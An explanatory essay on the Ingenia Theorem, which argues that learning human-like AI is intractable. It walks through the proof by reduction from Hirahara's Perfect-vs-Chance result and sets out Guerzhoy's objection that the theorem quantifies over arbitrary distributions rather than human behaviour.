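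Later signs of interest include the listing of computational neuroscience as a research interest on Kolokolova's CV and a spring 2018 stay at the Simons Institute's programme on the brain and computation. All of these links are circumstantial. Wareham is perhaps the most likely connection, having written papers with van Rooij, Adolfi, de Haan and Rich and taught a course with Kolokolova. But Wareham did not co-author the 2024 paper, and no source credits Wareham with introducing Kolokolova to them.

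The proof is close to Kolokolova's research because it depends on a theorem by Shuichi Hirahara that came out of work on the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, which Kolokolova had also studied. However, de Haan and van Rooij have published on computational complexity too, so the subject alone doesn't show that Kolokolova wrote the proof. The proof appears under all six authors' names, and the abstract for van Rooij's colloquium talk on the paper describes it as joint work (Universiteit Leiden, 2023).

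Kolokolova and her co-authors posted *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* as a preprint on 1 August 2023. By late June 2024 it had 22,140 views and 6,243 downloads on the preprint server, and they had uploaded a second version. The journal published the paper online on 27 September 2024 and included it in the December issue.

### An engineer with every advantage

Kolokolova and her co-authors wrote *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to counter a claim they had heard from AI companies, that present methods will soon and inevitably produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, rather than answering the claim by denying that the mind is a computer. A program that behaves like a human must then exist, since whatever produces human behaviour is one.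 The remaining question is whether anyone could find it in a reasonable time.

They pose this question through a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can collect as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias, whereas real developers work largely with text and images scraped from the internet. Ingenia may also use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. These concessions are meant to make the task easier, so if it is still intractable, the real task must be at least as hard.

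The authors also allow every candidate program to run in polynomial time, so the difficulty they claim to prove lies in finding the program, not in running it. Their claim is therefore consistent with van Rooij's long-standing argument that human cognition must itself be tractable, given how quickly people think with limited brains.

### AI-by-Learning

The authors had to define Ingenia's task mathematically before they could prove anything about it. They encode each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour b as a string of m bits. B is the set of all behaviours, and B_s is the subset that a human might show in situation s. Ingenia draws pairs (s, b) from a distribution D and writes programs in a language that can express at least feedforward neural networks, logic circuits or finite-state machines. The authors call this problem AI-by-Learning.

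Given: a whole number K and the ability to draw samples from D.

Task: find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n) over the random samples, satisfies

Pr_{s∼Dₙ}[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here δ and ε can be any non-negligible functions. A function f is non-negligible if there is a constant d such that f(n) ≥ 1/nᵈ for all sufficiently large n.

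The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking an appropriate behaviour at random. (The right-hand side is a single number only if B_s has the same size in every situation, which the authors seem to intend by a simplifying assumption.) K is the memory available for storing the program. Ingenia can buy more, but any particular attempt has some limit.

This is a very low standard. Suppose two of eight possible behaviours are appropriate in each situation, so blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n², Ingenia's program needs to be right only 25.01% of the time. If δ(n) is also 1/n², the learning method may fail to produce such a program in 9,999 out of 10,000 attempts.

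### Perfect-vs-Chance and Hirahara's theorem

To show that AI-by-Learning is hard, the authors use a reduction from a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance, which they describe as somewhat unnatural, with no special connection to human cognition.

Given: the ability to draw samples from a distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit; a whole number k; and a promise that one of these two cases applies:

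- Perfect: some efficient program M of size at most k satisfies Pr_{(x,y)∼D}[M(x) = y] = 1.
- Chance: every program M of size at most k, however slow, satisfies Pr_{(x,y)∼D}[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

Question: which case applies?

In this definition, δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the function δ(n) in AI-by-Learning. If n is 100 and δ is 0.01, the margin above one half is about 2⁻⁹⁵, which no feasible experiment could detect.

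The task is to tell whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The samples do not come with the program, and there are around 2ᵏ programs to try. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two cases unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The condition involves randomised algorithms because Hirahara's reduction makes random choices. Ker-I Ko had raised the question around 1990 and shown that no relativizing argument could establish NP-hardness here.

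Hirahara's proof uses the Nisan–Wigderson generator, on which Kolokolova and her co-authors had also based their 2016 learning algorithm. Hirahara uses it as a one-time encryption scheme, which is secure against any program that does not "know" a certain random function. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, a program knows a function to the extent that having the program shortens the function's description. Random functions have no short descriptions, so a small program can't know many of them.

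In slides on the result, Hirahara states a slightly stronger theorem than the 2024 paper needs. In Hirahara's version of the Chance case, even programs somewhat larger than the limit do no better than guessing. Every such instance also meets the weaker condition in Perfect-vs-Chance, so a solver for Perfect-vs-Chance would solve Hirahara's problem.

According to the slides, M computes a linear function in the Perfect case, which for bits means the parity of some fixed selection of the input bits. Finding a selection that fits the samples is easy, because it only requires solving a system of linear equations. However, writing down an arbitrary selection takes about n bits, and a learner allowed programs of that length could use this method to tell the cases apart. The hard instances must therefore have a size limit below about n, and they are hard because the program has to be short as well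 as accurate.

### The proof of the Ingenia Theorem

The authors call their main result the Ingenia Theorem. It states that AI-by-Learning is intractable, and the proof is by contradiction. Suppose some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Given an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, one can treat each string x as a situation and its label y as the appropriate behaviour, and set K equal to k. There are now only two behaviours, so blind guessing is right half the time. The procedure has four steps:

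1. Run the learner on samples from D and keep the program it produces.
2. Draw fresh samples and count how often the program gives the right label.
3. Repeat both steps many times and find the best score.
4. Answer "Perfect" if the best score is clearly above one half, and "Chance" otherwise.

In the Perfect case, some program of the permitted size is always right. With probability at least δ(n), the learner must produce a program whose accuracy is at least 1/2 + ε(n), though it need not be the perfect one. Running the learner enough times makes it almost certain that at least one run succeeds, and the test on fresh samples will reveal a successful one.

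In the Chance case, no program of size at most k is noticeably better than a coin toss, so AI-by-Learning places no useful demand on the learner, which may output any program within that size limit. Testing the program on fresh samples reveals its poor performance. The training samples would not work for this test, because a program could score well on them by memorising some of the answers.

Suppose, for example, that in the Perfect case the learner produces a program with 51% accuracy in one run out of ten, and something useless in the other nine. The probability that 44 independent runs all fail is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%, so 44 runs are enough for a 99% chance of at least one success.

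Each program then needs a test that can tell 51% from 50%, and a natural cutoff is 50.5%. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. It limits the probability that a score over N samples is too high by at least 0.005 to e^(−2N × 0.005²), and the same limit applies to scores that are too low. Reducing this limit to 1% takes about 92,000 samples. But testing 44 programs gives 44 opportunities for a useless one to pass by luck. Dividing the 1% among the tests raises the requirement to about 168,000 samples each, or roughly 7.4 million in total. The procedure then gives the wrong answer at most 1% of the time in the Chance case and at most about 2% in the Perfect case.

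The number of runs is proportional to 1/δ(n) and the number of samples per test to 1/ε(n)², apart from a logarithmic factor. If the learner's edge shrinks from 1% to 0.1%, each test needs about a hundred times as many samples. The total stays polynomial in n because δ(n) and ε(n) are at least 1/nᵈ for some d. If the edge shrank exponentially, the tests would be exponentially long and the argument would fail, so the definition requires both functions to be non-negligible.

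So a polynomial-time learner for AI-by-Learning would yield a polynomial-time randomised algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance and, by Hirahara's theorem, for every problem in NP. If no such algorithm exists, neither does the learner. The reduction requires the learner to work on any distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies, whether or not any human behaves that way. Guerzhoy (2024) objects to this requirement in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

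### What the authors conclude about AI

The authors' most direct conclusion is that AGI is not inevitable. They argue that anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed must have a procedure that finds the object in a realistic amount of time, and that the Ingenia Theorem shows no such procedure exists for human-like AI. They concede that the problem might be solvable for very simple situations, but hold that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data. The theorem does not establish that the amount would be astronomical, because it gives no rate of growth.

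Kolokolova and her co-authors also argue that existing systems cannot be solutions to AI-by-Learning, because developers either use tractable methods or stop an intractable one early. These systems must therefore depart from human behaviour in a huge number of situations, however impressive they seem, and anything built within the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". If a system looks very human-like, in their view, its testers have not been critical enough. They cite studies in which apparent likenesses to human speech recognition or language understanding broke down under stricter tests. Taken literally, the inference about existing systems is remarkable, because the theorem's standard for success is only slightly better than guessing.

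The authors extend the argument to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They consider each as open-ended as the whole mind, since a person can use language or reason about an unlimited range of situations. They also reject building a mind in pieces. If engineers could quickly model each capacity and quickly join the models together, they could quickly model all of cognition, which the theorem rules out. This shows only that at least one of the two stages must be intractable, without showing which.

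### Computation without "makeism"

More of the paper is about cognitive science than about the proof. In the field's early decades, many researchers saw AI as a way to study the mind, and psychologists published their models in AI journals. The authors want to restore that connection, but they think the early researchers made a mistake, which they call "makeism", that present enthusiasts are repeating. Makeists assume that cognition can be built in a computer and believe that building it is enough to explain it. Some also believe that building it is necessary. The authors find traces of makeism in Herbert Simon's announcement in 1957 that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and in Wendy Lehnert's work in the 1970s on programs that answer questions. If the Ingenia Theorem rules out building cognition in practice, cognitive scientists who follow makeism are pursuing a research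 programme that cannot succeed.

A later Radboud University news item about work by van Rooij and Guest illustrates the difference between building and explaining with tide tables. People made tables that predicted the tides long before anyone understood what causes them, and nobody would say that the tables explain the tides.

The alternative in the 2024 paper is to use computation to state and test theories. A theorist can define a capacity as a computational problem, specifying which inputs should lead to which outputs, without claiming to know how the brain solves it. This separation is useful because a problem can have many solutions. Many algorithms sort a list correctly, for example, and a brain, a computer or a group of people could carry out any of them. Observing that a system sorts correctly therefore does not show which algorithm it uses or what it is made of. Likewise, if a program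 behaves like a person, it does not follow that the person's mind works the same way.

Complexity theory can narrow the options. If a theory implies that people routinely solve an intractable problem, then something in the theory is probably wrong. The theorist can look for the smallest change that makes the problem tractable while keeping the theory's main idea, and the revised theory may make new predictions. If no such change can be found, the theorist may need to start again. Simulations can still serve as a kind of thought experiment, showing what would follow if a proposed mechanism were real. Kolokolova and her co-authors admit that such progress is slow, and they maintain that neither making minds nor explaining them can be automated.

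## Does the theorem show that human-like AI cannot be built by learning?

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, argues that the Ingenia Theorem does not show that human-like AI cannot be built by learning. He accepts that the proof can work for the problem as Kolokolova and her co-authors formally define it, but argues that this is different from the problem they set out to study, which is building a human-like AI. He posted the objection in 2024, and a version came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

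### One name for two distributions

D is the distribution of human behaviour when Dr. Ingenia's task is introduced, but in the proof it is whatever distribution an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The appendix therefore assumes a learner that succeeds "regardless of the distribution", provided that the distribution is sampleable. A learner might do well on human behaviour but fail on these other distributions, and then the reduction would not work.

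Under the usual assumption about randomised algorithms, the theorem shows that for every efficient learner there is some distribution on which it fails. This does not imply that every efficient learner fails on the particular distribution of human behaviour, which the conclusion about AI requires. Guerzhoy adds that the theorem's result is roughly what theorists have known since Valiant's work in 1984, namely that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn.

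He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. Some formulas are easy. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a formula is satisfiable if no clause contains more than two variables, as in the Krom formulas of Kolokolova's doctoral work, and Horn formulas are also easy. Showing that a given formula is hard requires looking at its structure. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, the rules of chess limit the moves people make, and the photographs people look at have regularities. Hirahara's hard distributions hide a random function behind an encryption scheme, and nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles them. Kolokolova's 2021 paper with Binnendyk and others depends on the same distinction, since its unconditional learning algorithm works only for product distributions.

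Guerzhoy also applies the proof to a task that machines can already do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, every step of the proof still holds, because nothing in it refers to people. The proof would therefore show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. Yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do it in 2012. Either engineers have done something intractable, or the proof is flawed, or the formal problem does not capture what it means for such a task to be intractable.

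One might defend the last option by pointing out that ImageNet is a finite collection, and that a result about how the computing resources needed grow with input size strictly implies nothing about any single size. That defense doesn't work against Guerzhoy's other example, in which the task is to tell images whose average brightness is below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from those above it. Images can have any number of pixels, and the task remains easy to learn at every size, but the adapted proof would rule it out too. The proof requires a programming language rich enough to express neural networks, logic circuits or finite-state machines, but this doesn't help, because a language that can express complicated programs can usually express simple ones as well.

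### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy thinks someone could conceivably reduce a known hard problem to learning from genuine human behaviour. They would have to define "human-like" mathematically, because the reduction must turn each instance of the hard problem into a distribution that provably counts as human behaviour. Sampleability is much too weak a condition, because it allows distributions in which people mostly produce strings that break the rules of every language. Guerzhoy would find a proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary highly interesting, but the paper does not contain one.

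Another possible repair relies on people's ability to follow algorithms. Kolokolova and her co-authors note that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. Human behaviour might then include the outputs of functions that no efficient learner can predict, such as encryption. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. People have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps may have an easier job. Removing the steps from the data can make the problem unnatural. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a one-time pad (a secret random string, used once) if the pad is missing from the data, but this is hardly an interesting limit on AI. People may also carry out only algorithms that are known, or close to known ones, and the training data could include code for these.

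The theorem's low standard of success also makes this repair harder. In AI-by-Learning, a program's score is its average over all situations. If encryption made up 1% of human behaviour, a program could fail at all of it and still do better than guessing on the other 99%. On real human behaviour, even a program that always answers "I don't know" might pass, because "I don't know" is a plausible reply in a fair share of situations, while a random string of bits almost never matches anything a person would do. A distribution is hard by this standard only if it is unpredictable almost everywhere. The low standard makes the theorem stronger as a statement about arbitrary distributions, but it makes the same statement less likely to be true of human behaviour.

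A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that lead a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no method is best on every problem, but for any particular computable function a good model exists. Convolutional neural networks, the kind that first did well on ImageNet, are thought to learn easily from photographs because their biases suit such images. Guerzhoy grants that nobody may ever find equally suitable biases for human behaviour as a whole, but nobody has proved that they can't be found.

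In the extreme case, a learning method could ignore its samples and print the right program. Kolokolova and her co-authors assume that some program generates human behaviour, so if the size limit is large enough, such a method exists, although nobody knows how to write it. No theorem can therefore rule out every efficient method for a single fixed distribution that a short enough program describes. A repaired theorem would have to cover a family of possible human distributions, or show that engineers cannot find the method, which is a different kind of claim.

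None of this shows that human-like AI can be learned, as Guerzhoy acknowledges. Neither he nor the authors have proved whether the structure of human behaviour makes learning tractable. He also agrees with them that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. That point does not depend on the theorem, because anyone who claims that success is certain must prove it.

### The authors' defence

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* relies heavily on the advantages it gives Ingenia, listed as idealisations (a) to (e): unbiased sampling, clean data, a free choice of methods (even ones other than machine learning), a very low standard of success and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. The paper concludes that the theorem grossly underestimates how hard the real task is.

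This would be a good argument if all their changes had made the task easier. But as Guerzhoy points out, they also required Ingenia's method to work on arbitrary sampleable distributions, which may make the task much harder, so the result is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. The formal problem also gives Ingenia only samples, whereas a real developer can choose a situation and ask people what they would do in it. Kolokolova's 2016 learning algorithm depends on such queries. It is still reasonable to think that messy data makes learning harder than perfect data would, but this doesn't tell us how hard it is to learn from perfect data.

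Kolokolova and her co-authors' second defence is that performance cannot scale up to situations of human complexity. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds in this claim an implicit argument that language models need exponentially many examples, as n-gram models do. (An n-gram model predicts the next word from how often short sequences of words have occurred.) The argument is sound for a learner that only memorises, because nobody could collect an example of each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations of 100 bits. A learner that exploits regularities does not need to see them all, but the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is regular enough for this.

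Kolokolova and her co-authors argue that existing systems often seem close to human behaviour, despite being far from it, because of the way researchers measure progress. Developers tend to treat a better score on some dataset as accuracy in general, and some abilities seem to emerge suddenly in larger models only under certain metrics. The co-authors expect a system with good scores to be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but this could be true even of a very accurate system. If all 2¹⁰⁰ situations were equally likely and a system went wrong in one in a million, it would have more than 10²⁴ errors, yet a tester would need about a million attempts to find one. The paper's own definition uses the probability of an appropriate behaviour, which is more informative than the number of errors. The co-authors' practical advice is still sound, because a high average can hide a systematic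 failure on unusual cases.

None of the six authors appears to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. Van Rooij and Guest, writing without Kolokolova, still rely on the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which *Current Directions in Psychological Science* published in June. In a preprint, they say that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The preprint does not discuss the objection about distributions, but a footnote relevant to the ImageNet argument states that AI systems cannot predict human performance "in a domain-general sense" but may do so on "well-circumscribed tasks".

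On this view, ImageNet is not a counterexample because it is a narrowly defined task. But the formal definition of AI-by-Learning does not measure how general a task is. The instances that make the problem hard come from Perfect-vs-Chance and require only a single yes-or-no label. The claim that generality makes human behaviour unlearnable would need a separate proof.

### What evolution can tell us

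In the same 2026 workshop paper, Guerzhoy points out that a physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If P ≠ NP makes producing such organisms intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here, perhaps one that we observe only because we are its result. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event. He concludes that arguments about the limits of language models that assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question.

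The argument doesn't apply to the Ingenia Theorem itself, because evolution was not an instance of AI-by-Learning. It didn't have to match samples of human behaviour, and any organism that survived and reproduced was good enough. At most, the argument counts against broader claims, such as the authors' remark that there is no way to automate the creation of minds.

Guerzhoy's own objection to the theorem weakens his argument from evolution. Intractability describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger, but evolution produced one species, with brains of roughly one size, over billions of years and with a planet full of organisms as its trials. The general problem could be intractable while this instance was feasible, just as satisfiability is hard in general but many formulas are easy. Humans could then exist without P = NP and without a freak event.

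Three of the six authors had already written about evolution and intractability. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examined three theories that say people think quickly because evolution gave them suitable mental machinery. One theory credits people with a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, each suited to certain circumstances. Rich and colleagues showed that under all three theories, finding the right machinery is itself an intractable problem, so appealing to evolution only moves the difficulty. This is a fair criticism of theories that use evolution to explain why thought is tractable. It is a weaker reply to Guerzhoy, because a problem can be intractable in general without evolution having faced a hard case of it on Earth. Human existence proves that a physical process can produce human minds with finite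 time and matter, but it gives little idea of the resources engineers would need to do so by learning from data.

### The forecasts and the AI of late 2026

Alongside the theorem, Kolokolova and her co-authors forecast informally that systems built in the next few decades would not capture even one substantive human capacity, such as reasoning, and that rigorous tests would quickly expose the difference. Evidence about performance can test these forecasts, and so far it is mixed. By November 2026, AI had written the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Aaronson described. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called the result the year's most important so far in computational complexity, Kolokolova's own field. The proofs are hard to reconcile with the idea that learned systems cannot cope with problems of real complexity. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2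 Astra at real work?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reported that none of six recent models met the standard the group expects of its staff on any task drawn from its own work. The models tended to rely on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These results fit the prediction that stricter tests reveal shortcomings, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the staff standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, far from the co-authors' picture of systems "off by light-years". Neither result settles whether the systems are human-like, since a proof can be correct whether or not a person would have written it that way, and work can fall below a professional standard in thoroughly human ways. Nor can any such result confirm or refute the Ingenia Theorem, a conditional statement about learners that must handle every sampleable distribution.
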